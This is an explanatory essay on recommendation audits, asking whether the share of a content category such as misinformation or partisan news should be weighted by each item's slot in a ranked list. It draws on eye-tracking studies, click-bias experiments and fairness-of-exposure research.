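# Should position count? Weighting recommended items by slot when auditing exposure to a content category

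## What a recommendation audit counts, and where position comes in

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the videos, posts, articles or products each person sees on a site. In a recommendation audit, the auditor collects these lists, decides which items belong to a category of interest, such as misinformation or partisan news, and reports how much of the lists that category takes up. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) define an audit as a "systematic statistical probing of an online platform" that aims to uncover socially problematic behaviour in its algorithms. The probing has to be statistical because the lists are personal. A single alarming homepage could result from almost anything its owner once clicked on, so an auditor needs many lists, gathered under conditions that someone else can repeat.

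Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later design, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names that suggest different races and compare the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They also remarked that audit studies tend to report simple percentages because the results may have to persuade a judge. Platform audits have kept this habit. In a guide for regulators, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) gives "this proportion of search results contained this term" as an example of a statement an audit can support.

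Yet Sandvig and colleagues open with a case where a simple percentage could have missed the problem. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that listed flights from many carriers. Its staff noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best one for the query, and they chose display rules that favoured American's own flights. Rival flights were still listed, but further down, so an auditor who counted American's share of the listed flights might have found nothing wrong. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose, on request, the criteria they used to rank flights and the weight of each.

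### Collecting the lists

Academic groups run many of the published audits, but campaign groups, journalists and platforms run them too. Regulators also have reasons to audit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of one that wants to know whether a platform disproportionately amplifies COVID-19 misinformation. Access mostly determines what any of them can collect.

Outsiders usually rely on sock puppets, automated or staged accounts that pose as ordinary users. Tomlein and colleagues ran theirs on YouTube in March 2021. Each bot watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory, for up to 30 minutes each, and then 40 videos debunking it. After every video, it saved the recommendations beside the player (normally 20) and on the homepage. After every second video, it ran five searches. The researchers used ten bots for each of five topics because YouTube's output varies between runs.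 In a trial, repeated runs with the same settings shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. The bots also stored each video's position in its list. An auditor who doesn't record position can't recover it later, since the list will have changed by the next visit.

Scripted bots behave rather mechanically. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model run 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter), each with a fixed persona. The model read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts logged more than 200,000 post views in 24 days.

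Another source is volunteers, who install a browser extension or hand over data from their own accounts. Their behaviour is real, but Tomlein and colleagues point out that an auditor can't separate the algorithm's influence from everything else acting on them, and that it is hard to keep them active. Some donated data also has no order. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected the pages and groups that 1,115 users followed, sampled a tenth of these, and retrieved 193 million posts. These posts could have reached people, but they have no slots, so an auditor can't weight them by position.

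Platform logs are the richest source and the hardest to get. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses six months of records from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 95,143 recommended items, each with its user, date, rank and article. Even these logs show only that an item was in someone's list, not that the person saw it.

The auditor must also decide where on the site to collect data. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from Kyrgyzstan, used the homepage grid, search results, autoplay and the sidebar. Position can also affect the data before anyone computes a score. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) had puppets follow chains of recommendations, with at least 40 options at each step. One puppet always took the first option and another always took the last. Three more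 followed paths that the researchers had drawn at random, with odds favouring the higher slots to mimic users' preferences. Data from those three paths therefore already leans towards the videos that the higher slots lead to.

### Labelling the items

Every item then gets a category label. In the simplest scheme, the label is 1 if the item belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. Morosini and colleagues, for example, label posts as political or not, and as right-leaning or not, and compute the right-leaning share over all posts rather than over the political ones. If a feed of fifty posts has only one political post, and that post is right-leaning, the feed scores 2% on their measure, but it would score 100% if they divided by political posts only.

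Misinformation audits often use a stance score instead, giving +1 to an item that promotes a false claim, −1 to one that debunks it, and 0 to anything else. Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, sorted 2,943 distinct YouTube videos this way and found 462 promoting, 501 debunking and 1,980 neutral or unrelated. The average stance is about −0.01, close to the 0 that a collection with no conspiracy videos would score, although nearly 16% of these videos promote a conspiracy theory. Because a stance average measures the balance between promoting and debunking items, an audit of how much promoting material is present needs the 1-or-0 label.

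Labels contain errors, whether people or language models assign them. Tomlein and colleagues watched and coded the videos themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance and equals 1 when coders always agree. It was 0.815 among themselves and 0.688 against the labels from an earlier audit. Language models now do much of this work. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues gave each video's transcript to three models and took the majority answer. The models reached a majority on partisan stance, which had five possible answers, for 89.4% of videos, and the analysis concentrates on those.

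A label can also be a matter of degree. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) scored videos by how closely their text resembled false claims that fact-checkers had collected. After their puppets browsed news articles in a browser that allows tracking, the recommended videos' similarity to those claims rose by 0.0134. Such scores can be averaged as easily as any others, but it is hard to tell from a rise of 0.0134 how many misleading videos a person would see.

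### From labels to one number

Write x_r for the label of the item in slot r, counting from 1 at the top, and w_r for the weight the auditor gives to that slot. For a list of n items,

share = Σ w_r x_r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n, where w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n = 1.

If the weights sum to 1 and none is negative, the score stays on the same scale as the labels, which is 0 to 1 for yes-or-no labels and −1 to +1 for stances. Each weight sets how much the label in its slot counts toward the score. If w_1 is 0.3, replacing a harmless item in the top slot with a category item raises the category's share by 30 percentage points.

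If every weight is 1/n, the formula becomes the number of category items divided by the length of the list. This is the equal-weight share, and it is probably what most readers imagine when they hear that 20% of recommendations were misinformation. It is still a weighted share, with the tenth slot counting exactly as much as the first. Any other set of weights gives a rank-weighted share. The rule that sets the weights is a weighting curve, which may fall gently or steeply down the list. Tomlein and colleagues used both kinds of average in one audit. They scored the recommendations beside a video with the plain average of stances, which they call the normalised score, and scored search results with SERP-MS (search result page misinformation score), whose weights decrease down the list.

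Some videos have no label, either because they disappear before anyone codes them or because the coders can't classify them. With equal weights, the auditor can drop such an item and divide by a smaller n. With unequal weights, the auditor also has to decide whether the items below the gap keep their original slots or move up one.

A platform's figure comes from many lists, so the auditor has to average again. Morosini and colleagues compute an equal-weight share for each account on each day, average the days within an account, and then average the accounts, so that an account active on more days doesn't count for more. Pooling all the items gives a different answer. Suppose one account sees 10 items, 2 of them in the category, and another sees 30 items, 3 of them in the category. The average of the two shares is 15%, while the pooled share is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. Ibrahim and colleagues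 dealt with unequal lengths by pairing each Republican-trained account with a Democratic-trained one and cutting both to the length of the shorter. The account-level number is often a simple proportion. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used the share of recommended videos in each category to check that TikTok had picked up the political leaning the researchers had trained into an account.

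### Two lists

Consider two lists of ten recommendations, with 1 marking an item in the category.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Equal-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| List B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |

Which list exposes the user more to the category depends on what the auditor means by exposure and on how people use the page. Someone who reads to the bottom sees two such items on List A and three on List B, while someone who looks only at the top item sees one on List A and none on List B. Under the formula, List A scores w_1 + w_6 and List B scores w_4 + w_5 + w_9, so the choice of weights determines which list scores higher.

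### What hangs on the answer

Researchers can use these numbers to compare platforms. Zaman and colleagues put political content at 18% of what their Facebook users could have seen, and compared this with research finding that as much as a third of tweets by US adults were political. Neither figure comes from ranked lists. When an auditor does have ranked lists, the choice of weights can change which platform looks worse. If List A were typical of one platform and List B of another, the second would look worse under equal weights but better under sufficiently top-heavy weights.

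The choice of weights can also change the result when an auditor judges a change to an algorithm or compares two feeds. Morosini and colleagues measure how much X's algorithm amplifies a category by dividing the category's share of the algorithmic feed by its share of the chronological feed and subtracting 1. If List B is the algorithmic feed and List A is the chronological one, equal weights give an amplification of 50%. Weights that give the category a larger share in List A make the figure negative, and the auditor would report suppression.

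Tomlein and colleagues compared their results with those of a mid-2019 audit to check whether YouTube had kept its pledge to act on misinformation. For recommendations on the anti-vaccination topic, the normalised score had worsened from −0.28 to about 0, mainly because the share of debunking videos had fallen from 29% to 9%. A plain average can reflect that kind of change, but it stays the same when a platform moves the same videos up or down the page, because it weights every slot equally.

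Audit findings can also become public accusations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) reported that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did from theirs. The OECD's incident database then listed the finding as a verdict, under the title *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026).

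Some accusations rest on much less data. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Algorithmic Escalation* (2026) ran two Instagram accounts through 45-minute sessions on three days. By the third day, antisemitic material made up 31% of one account's content and 18% of the other's, according to The Times of Israel's *Instagram pushes mainstream wellness users toward antisemitic content, watchdog says*. Israel National News reports that the first account had 59 classifiable videos over the whole study, so one video changes that account's overall share by 1.7 percentage points.

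Companies contest such figures. *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (Dupré, 2026) described a feed that had filled with antisemitic posts within an hour. Meta replied that setting up an account in this way "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". Companies could also dispute a figure by pointing to position. If a critic correctly said that 30% of the recommendations in List B were in the category, the company could answer, also correctly, that none of the first three were.

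## Offered, seen or clicked: what exposure means

The critic and the company in that example mean different things by exposure. The critic counts what the platform offered. The company's answer matters only if people seldom look past the third slot, so it is a claim about what they saw. Either side could also have counted what people clicked. Researchers use "exposure" for all of these, sometimes within a single definition. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes an item's exposure as how often a system recommends it and at which rank, which combines the offer with the slot. Mansoury and Mobasher (2023), in *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation*, distinguish exposure from recommendation, since an item recommended at the bottom of the list gets no exposure if the user never examines it.

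### Three counts of the same list

If exposure means what the platform offered, each item counts once because the platform listed it once. The measure is the category's equal-weight share of the list. An auditor needs only the list to calculate it, so it suits audits that use scripted sock puppets, which have no attention to measure.

What people see depends on the examination probability of each slot, the chance that a user looks at the item there. Write it v_r for slot r. With yes-or-no labels, an average user sees Σ v_r x_r category items out of Σ v_r items in all. Dividing the one by the other gives a rank-weighted share with the weights

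w_r = v_r / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n).

Under this meaning, the weights are estimates of how people behave, so the auditor isn't free to choose them. They can be wrong, and someone with better data can correct them. Dividing to get a share also removes information about how many category items people see. If everyone looked at every slot half as often, that number would halve but the share would stay the same, so the number is worth reporting as well.

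*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) models the chance of a click as the chance that the user examines the item times the chance that the item is relevant to them. Relevance varies from item to item, so no weighting curve can show which items people opened. For that, the auditor needs click records and counts each item once per click. A missing click is ambiguous, as *Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, because the user may have had no interest in the item or may never have examined it.

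To see how far the counts can diverge, suppose a platform shows Lists A and B from the previous section to 100 people each. On both lists, 100, 80, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 5 and 5 of them look at slots 1 to 10, which makes 400 looks per list. Suppose also that people open a category item on one look in five and any other item on two looks in five. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What the auditor counts | Weight of an item | Category's share of List A | Category's share of List B |
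|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | The same in every slot | 2 of 10 items, 20% | 3 of 10 items, 30% |
| Seen | Examination probability of its slot | 130 of 400 looks, 32.5% | 95 of 400 looks, 23.8% |
| Opened | Number of clicks on it | 26 of 134 clicks, 19.4% | 19 of 141 clicks, 13.5% |

List B offers more of the category, but people see and open more of it on List A. Because people in this example tend to avoid the category, it makes up a smaller share of what they click than of what they look at. The share of clicks can also be the larger one. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) measured partisan and unreliable news in the search results participants received, in the results they followed, and in everything they engaged with. As the title indicates, this news made up a larger share of what participants engaged with than of the results they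 were shown. An auditor who used engagement as a stand-in for exposure would have overstated how much of this news was in Google's results.

### A news app's lists and its clicks

Park's audit of a mobile news app shows how little the articles users click can overlap with the ones they are offered. The logs contain 4,613 recommended lists and 17,512 clicks from January to June 2026. Park could link 17,232 of the clicks to information about the article, and for 11,440 of those the user had a logged list on the same day. Only 11.29% of these 11,440 clicks went to an article on that day's list.

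Some of those matches are coincidence, because popular stories appear both in lists and among clicks. Park's baseline is the chance that the clicked article would appear in a list of the same length drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day. It is 9.13%. The gap between the actual match rate and this baseline is 2.16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 4.37. Listing the articles that the app recommended most often to other users that day would have matched 9.52% of the clicks.

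The match is closer near the top. The first five slots contained the clicked article for 4.99% of clicks, against a baseline prediction of 3.41%, a ratio of 1.47. For the first twenty slots the ratio is 1.28. Slots 11 to 20 add 3.29 points to the observed share and 3.06 points to the baseline, so about nine-tenths of the excess over the first twenty slots comes from the first ten. This pattern does not by itself justify top-heavy weights, because a recommender normally puts the articles most likely to appeal to a user at the top, and those would attract more clicks even if users read every slot with equal care.

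Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app. Headline modules accounted for 65.4%, category tabs for 14.0% and the home feed for 9.3%. Even among clicks through category tabs, where the match was closest, only 17.93% went to an article on the day's list. A category's share of this app's clicks would therefore mostly reflect what people opened from the headlines, and no reweighting of the recommended lists would reproduce it.

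Park also compared how varied the two records were. The largest category made up 37% of recommended items, while the largest among clicks made up 69%. Normalised entropy is 1 when items spread evenly over their categories and 0 when they all fall into one. It was 0.835 for recommendations and 0.540 for clicks.

Part of that gap arises because users click on far fewer articles than they are recommended. Somebody who clicks three times can reach at most three categories, while their recommendation lists may hold hundreds of articles. Park therefore drew random samples from each user's recommended items, as many as the user had clicks, and repeated the comparison. The entropy gap was only 0.032 among the 284 users with at least five clicks, and 0.010 among those with at least ten. More of the difference in concentration remained. For 251 users with fuller records, the largest category's share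 was still 6.9 points higher among clicks than among the matched recommendations. The sum of the squared category shares, another measure of concentration, was 0.082 higher. The two category mixes also still differed widely, by 0.471 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

A category's equal-weight share doesn't have this problem. Its expected value is the same for a random sample of three items as for three hundred, although the smaller sample is much noisier. An auditor who moves from shares to measures of diversity has to match the number of items first.

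As Park warns, these lists do not record what users viewed. The logs also lack the order of events within a day, so some users may have clicked an article before the app recommended it. A click shows that someone opened the article, not that they read it. The audit therefore measures what the app offered and what users opened, but not what they saw. To estimate that, an auditor would need examination probabilities from another source.

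### Who receives a category

Click records also depend on which people the system showed each item to. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters, using KuaiRand, a public dataset from a short-video platform. The platform sometimes replaced a randomly chosen video in a recommended list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The study compared these random insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos.

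People watched 33.6% of a video on average under ordinary serving and 13.3% under random insertion. Averages for the 38 content categories differed by 19.4 points between the two logs. Most of that difference was an overall shift across categories, and the differences that remained after removing it averaged 4.9 points. The categories ranked in a fairly similar order by share watched, with a rank correlation of 0.78. For clicks the correlation was 0.44, and only six of the ten most-clicked categories under random insertion were also in the top ten under ordinary serving.

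Zhang and colleagues attribute 72.8% of the average gap in watching to differences in watching the same videos, and the rest to the mix of videos, since the ordinary system showed some videos in a category far more than others. They don't claim this breakdown is causal, because the two sets of viewings could also differ in time, context or slot. The dataset doesn't record slots, so it can't show whether the gap changes by slot. The comparison also leaves out about half of the ordinary users, mostly because they had seen videos from fewer than five categories.

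Still, the rate at which people open or watch items in a category evidently isn't fixed, so an auditor can't safely apply click rates from one platform's logs to lists that sock puppets collected on another. A platform that has recently inserted items at random can correct for some of this. When the researchers estimated an adjustment for each category in late April 2022 and applied it to early May, the average error fell from 18.5 points to 2.5. Outsiders can't make this correction because they can't insert videos into other people's feeds. Counting what was offered avoids the problem, because the auditor then wants to measure the serving policy's choices.

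### Exposure as something owed to makers

Much of the mathematics of position-weighted exposure comes from research with another purpose, which is to ask whether the people who make or sell items get a fair share of attention. Singh and Joachims argue that ranking systems have responsibilities to the items they rank, such as job applicants, as well as to users. They define the exposure of item i as

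Exposure(i) = Σ P_ij v_j, summed over the slots j,

where P_ij is the probability that the system places the item in slot j and v_j is the fraction of users who examine that slot.

In Singh and Joachims's example, employers see six applicants: three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, followed by three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If the chance of being examined falls logarithmically from 1 at the top, the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. Singh and Joachims call this 30% less exposure, which is roughly the difference in percentage points; relative to the men's exposure, the women's is 45% lower. Depending on the application, they would require equal average exposure for both groups, exposure in proportion to average relevance, or click rates in proportion to average relevance.

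Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply a similar idea to individuals. They have in mind sites such as Airbnb and Uber, where a low slot can cost someone income. Two equally good hosts can't occupy the same slot, so no single ranking is likely to be fair to both. Biega and colleagues therefore add up each person's attention and relevance over a series of rankings and require that

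total attention / total relevance

is the same for everyone. A host who gets too low a slot today can make up for it with a higher one tomorrow.

Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, define expected exposure as the average attention an item receives over repeated samples of the same query. Items of equal relevance should get equal expected exposure. A fixed order always breaks this rule, so the system has to vary the order from one request to the next. Diaz and colleagues measure unfairness by comparing the list of exposures that a system produces, ε, with the exposures ε* from an ideal system, which would put the relevant items first and shuffle those of equal relevance:

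‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖².

On the right, ‖ε‖² is larger when exposure concentrates on a few items, and ε·ε* is larger when relevant items get more exposure. The last term is constant for a given query. A system that always shows the same perfect order does well on relevance but badly on concentration.

### What a content audit can borrow

A content audit measures what reaches viewers, and some of these tools can be used for that directly. Adding up Singh and Joachims's exposure over every item in a category gives the expected number of those items that a user sees. This is Σ v_r x_r again, averaged over the orders the system might produce. Averaging over repeated requests, as Diaz and colleagues do, also suits auditors, who already repeat their runs because platforms vary their lists.

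The fairness comparison doesn't suit an audit, because items can get equal exposure however many of them belong to the category. If a platform shuffled the same ten items on every visit, each would get the same expected exposure, whether two of them were misinformation or nine. That would be fair to the items' makers, but if nine were misinformation, viewers would see almost nothing else. An audit has to divide the category's exposure by the total exposure of all items on the list, not by the number of items in the category.

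Relevance is a bigger problem for auditors. In fairness research it stands for what an item deserves, and Biega and colleagues take it from the system's own predictions. A conspiracy video may well be highly relevant to a sock puppet that has already watched forty of them, so a system could give it a lot of attention and still satisfy the rule. An auditor who adjusted for relevance would excuse the pattern they set out to find. Biega and colleagues do allow relevance to be left out in some cases, such as an informational list of election candidates, where each candidate should perhaps get the same attention.

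Extra attention from one searcher can make up for neglect by another when the audit concerns a host on a rental site, but one viewer's low exposure does not offset another's high exposure. If one person sees ten misleading videos and nine people see none, the average is one each, although nobody saw exactly one. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) extends expected exposure to six measures. They compare actual with target exposure for single items or groups of items, and for single users, groups of users or all users together. Suppose a group of items gets 0.4 more exposure than its target with one user and 0.4 less with another. The measure for all users averages these deviations before squaring and comes to 0, while the measure for single users squares them first and comes to 0.16, so only the second detects the difference. An auditor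 could use the category as the group of items, but would have to set a target. Zero is a natural target for misinformation, whereas any target for partisan news is a political judgement.

Simple position models also assume that the slot alone determines how likely people are to look. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visual outliers draw more attention than such models predict, and proposes showing users fewer rankings whose exposure is unknown. An auditor, however, must score whatever list the platform produced. If misleading videos have more striking thumbnails, slot-based examination probabilities will understate how often people see them. Diaz and colleagues also consider a model in which people may stop once they find something relevant, so the chance of seeing slot 5 depends on what is in slots 1 to 4. Under this model, one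 fixed set of weights can't be right for every list.

### When attention does harm

Fairness research generally treats exposure as a benefit to whoever receives it. Li and colleagues question how large the benefit is, since a restaurant, for example, may gain more from a high slot at peak hours than at other times. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) questions whether exposure is a benefit at all. It considers software agents that start conversations for users of a dating platform, where the person exposed is the one who gets the message. If this person welcomes the contact with probability e, the contact has a value of e and imposes a burden of 1 − e.

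Leshchikova and colleagues prove that equal exposure and equal burden generally can't both hold. When a platform contacts two groups at the same rate, the less willing group receives more unwanted contact. They estimate the size of this effect with a survey of 2,499 users, in which women's willingness was 0.30 standard deviations below men's. If the platform contacts the most willing tenth of each group, women receive 1.69 times as much unwanted contact per head as men. To equalise the burden while contacting a tenth of all users, it would have to contact women at 0.70 times the rate for men. Equal contact rates reduce welcome contacts by only 2.3% compared with ignoring gender, so the serious conflict is between equal exposure and equal burden.

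Exposure can look fairer even as the burden gets worse. In a simulation based on the survey, the researchers doubled the error in the platform's estimates of women's willingness. Women's contact rate rose from 0.62 to 0.90 times men's, but the platform chose more of the wrong women, so women's burden rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times men's.

Content auditors already accept that an extra view can be harmful, but the formula is harder for them to use. Its numbers come from stated willingness on one dating platform and concern messages from agents, not lists of content. It also makes burden depend on unwillingness. That is reasonable for spam or unrequested gore, but not for misinformation, because viewers who welcome an anti-vaccination video may be the most likely to act on it. Leshchikova and colleagues let the intensity of harm vary, but they still multiply it by 1 − e, so the formula assigns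 no harm to a fully willing viewer. For misinformation, auditors do better to estimate how much of it people see and make the case about harm separately.

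## The argument for weighting: attention falls down the list

To estimate how much of a category people see, an auditor has to allow for recommendations that nobody looks at. The case for weighting by slot starts from there, and it has four premises:

1. The audit is about what people see.
2. People see items in higher slots more often than items in lower ones.
3. The fall in attention is large enough to change the audit's result.
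4. Researchers know the shape of the fall well enough to put it into a formula.

If all four premises are true, each slot should count in proportion to its examination probability, and an equal-weight share gives the wrong answer. The first premise is a choice about what to measure, and an auditor who counts what the platform offered can reject it. The other three are claims about how people behave. Showing that attention falls is much easier than measuring how far, and most of the measurements come from search engines.

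### Watching people read search results

Eye tracking is the most direct way to find out what people look at. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had 34 Cornell undergraduates use Google to answer ten questions, and got usable eye-movement data from 29. For some questions the students had to find a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and for others a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The researchers counted fixations, the pauses of about a fifth to a third of a second in which people take in most of what they read.

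The students generally read from the top down. They looked at the first two results almost equally often, and then attention dropped. Before clicking on the first result, they had looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% and the sixth only 4%. Only the first five or six results fitted on the screen, and students who scrolled past them looked at the remaining ones about equally often. Attention therefore dropped abruptly at the edge of the screen, and on a phone that drop would presumably come at a different position in the list.

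The first result got far more clicks than the second, although the students had looked at both nearly as often. An auditor who based weights on these clicks would greatly underestimate how often the second slot is seen.

### Separating the slot from the item

Google's first result may have drawn more clicks than its second because it was usually better. As in the news app's logs, a raw click rate mixes the effect of the slot with the appeal of the item the system put there. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites a February 2017 count in which the first three search results received 62.3% of clicks. We can't tell from that figure alone how much their position contributed.

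The size of the error follows from Singh and Joachims's click model. If c_r is the click rate in slot r, v_r the examination probability as before, and q_r the chance that someone who looks at the item clicks on it, then c_r = v_r q_r. Comparing slots 1 and 5 gives

c_1 / c_5 = (v_1 / v_5) × (q_1 / q_5).

Suppose everyone looks at slot 1 and half of people look at slot 5. Suppose also that the item in slot 1 appeals to 20% of those who look at it and the item in slot 5 to 10%. The click rates are then 20% and 5%, so slot 1 gets four times the clicks but only twice the attention.

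Clicks can also feed back into the order. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023) describes how papers in high slots collect more clicks and downloads, then more citations, and so rise further in later searches. After a few rounds, a click log can't show whether an item is popular because it is good or because it started near the top.

If a platform shuffles its lists, every slot gets the same mix of good and bad items on average, so q_1 / q_5 becomes 1 and only the effect of the slot remains. *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds* (Jeunen, 2023) describes shuffling as an intervention on rank, which stops the platform's estimate of an item's quality from determining its position. Without shuffling, an analyst needs another source of variation in the order, such as past changes to the ranking system.

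Reversing a list is a cruder way to get the same comparison. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, paid 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 computing questions on a simulated copy of Google. The system showed some lists in Google's order and others upside down. These are the shares of first clicks that Google's best and worst results received in each position:

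| | At the top of the list | At the bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|
| The result Google ranked first | 70% | 10% |
| The result Google ranked tenth | 41% | 2% |

In Google's own order, the figures were 70% for the top slot and 2% for the bottom slot, a ratio of 35 to 1. Averaging the two orders, so that each result appears equally often in each slot, changes the figures to about 56% and 6%, or roughly 9 to 1. The slot still matters a great deal, but the corrected ratio is about a quarter of the raw one. A separate group of 14 students ranked some of the same results in scrambled order and largely agreed with Google about which were best, so the students in the main group weren't simply failing to notice bad results.

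### Did they see it and pass, or never see it?

Shuffling removes differences between items, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining difference in clicks is a difference in looking. In a second phase, Joachims and colleagues showed some participants Google's order, some the same results with the top two swapped, and some the whole list reversed. Judges rated which of the top two results looked more promising. The useful cases are those in which a participant clicked on exactly one of the two:

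| | Clicks on the top result when it was the better one | Clicks on the top result when the second was better |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 19 of 20 | 5 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 10 of 17 |

People favoured the top result even when the one below it was better. Only 16 people in this phase had usable eye data, so the numbers are small. People generally look at both results, so a difference in looking can't easily explain the preference. Joachims and colleagues call it trust bias, meaning that people give the search engine's top result the benefit of the doubt.

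For an auditor, trust adds another term to the formula. If t_r is the extra push that an item gets from its slot after someone has looked at it, then

c_r = v_r t_r q_r.

Randomizing the order cancels q_r but leaves t_r, so weights taken from clicks on shuffled lists still fall too steeply down the list for an audit of what people see. They may be right for an audit of what people open.

Keane and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, satisficing, in which people take the first result that looks good enough. They cite earlier work that found the same preference for top items in plain text lists, where there was no famous search engine to trust. Under satisficing, people who click near the top often never reach the lower results, so those results get fewer clicks because fewer people look at them. The two explanations can predict the same clicks but imply different numbers of people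 who saw a misleading item in slot 2.

Both are probably at work, in proportions that vary with the system. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), 21 people in three workshops tried to find problems in search results from an older keyword-based ranker and a newer neural one. Participants scrutinised the neural ranker less because it seemed competent, and so missed manipulated results. If trust grows as rankings improve, a correction estimated on Google in 2005 won't fit a recommender in 2026.

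### Shuffled lists outside search

There is less evidence from lists that people browse without a question in mind. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, showed paid online workers a page of 100 science stories and asked them to recommend the ones they thought important. In one group of 199 people, each participant saw the stories in a new random order, so the share who recommended a story measured its appeal regardless of its slot. They then compared the number of recommendations that stories received in each slot with the number the stories' appeal would predict.

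A story at the top got about five times as much attention, measured by recommendations, as one lower down. The most appealing stories were about four times as appealing as the least, so the slot mattered roughly as much as the story. Attention also rose slightly at the end of the list, perhaps because some people start from the bottom or want to look thorough. Because the measure counts recommendations, it can't separate looking from choosing. The setting also probably exaggerates the effect. Participants earned 12 cents, and anyone who tried to finish with fewer than five actions got a message asking for five recommendations. A bored worker could meet that request without scrolling far, although the researchers excluded people who recommended more than 20 stories or failed a simple arithmetic check.

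The same experiment shows how feedback distorts vote counts. In two runs, the page put the stories with the most recommendations so far at the top. The order had mostly settled after 50 people, and among the most appealing quarter of stories, the votes in one run had no clear relation to the votes in the other. Participants could not see how many recommendations a story had. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) estimate that displaying these counts adds an influence about half as strong as that of position or content.

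The largest experiment on a working recommender is *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018). Over five months in 2017, the researchers delivered about ten million recommendations of related articles, in vertical lists of six, to users of the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef. They shuffled about half of the recommendations. If the slot made no difference, each slot in the shuffled lists would have had the same click rate.

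| | Average click rate, shuffled lists | Click rate in the top slot, shuffled lists | Click rate in the top slot, recommender's own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowiport | 0.123% | 0.189% | 0.243% |
| JabRef | 0.683% | 1.276% | 1.281% |

The top slot got 53% more clicks than average on Sowiport and 87% more on JabRef. The last two columns show how much the recommender's ordering had inflated the raw figures. The raw click rate for the top slot is more than a quarter too high on Sowiport but almost exactly right on JabRef, so the confound can be large on one site and negligible on another even when the same company supplies the recommendations. One explanation Collins and colleagues consider for the slot's strong effect is that the six articles were so similar in relevance that people just chose the most convenient one.

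Relevance still affected what people clicked. Articles picked at random from the whole collection got a click rate of only 0.012%. On Sowiport, the most relevant article in a list raised the click rate of whichever slot it appeared in, including the last, by an average of 29%, so some users must have been reading to the end. Collins and colleagues also note that two smaller user studies had different results from theirs. One found that the slot mattered less than the item when the researchers encouraged people to examine the list closely, and the other found that the slot had no effect.

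Neither Sowiport nor JabRef is much like YouTube or TikTok, where most content audits take place. More recent logs from entertainment and news apps would be a better match, but Park's records list slots for items that were not randomly ordered, and KuaiRand doesn't include the slots of its randomly inserted items.

### How much the fall changes a share

Even a steep fall in attention may leave an audit's result unchanged. Subtracting the equal-weight share from the rank-weighted share gives

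Σ (w_r − 1/n) x_r,

which is positive when category items tend to sit in slots with above-average weight and negative when they tend to sit in the others. If they are spread evenly over the slots, the difference averages out to zero however steep the curve is. The third premise thus depends on the platform as well as on the user: attention has to fall, and the category has to cluster near one end of the list.

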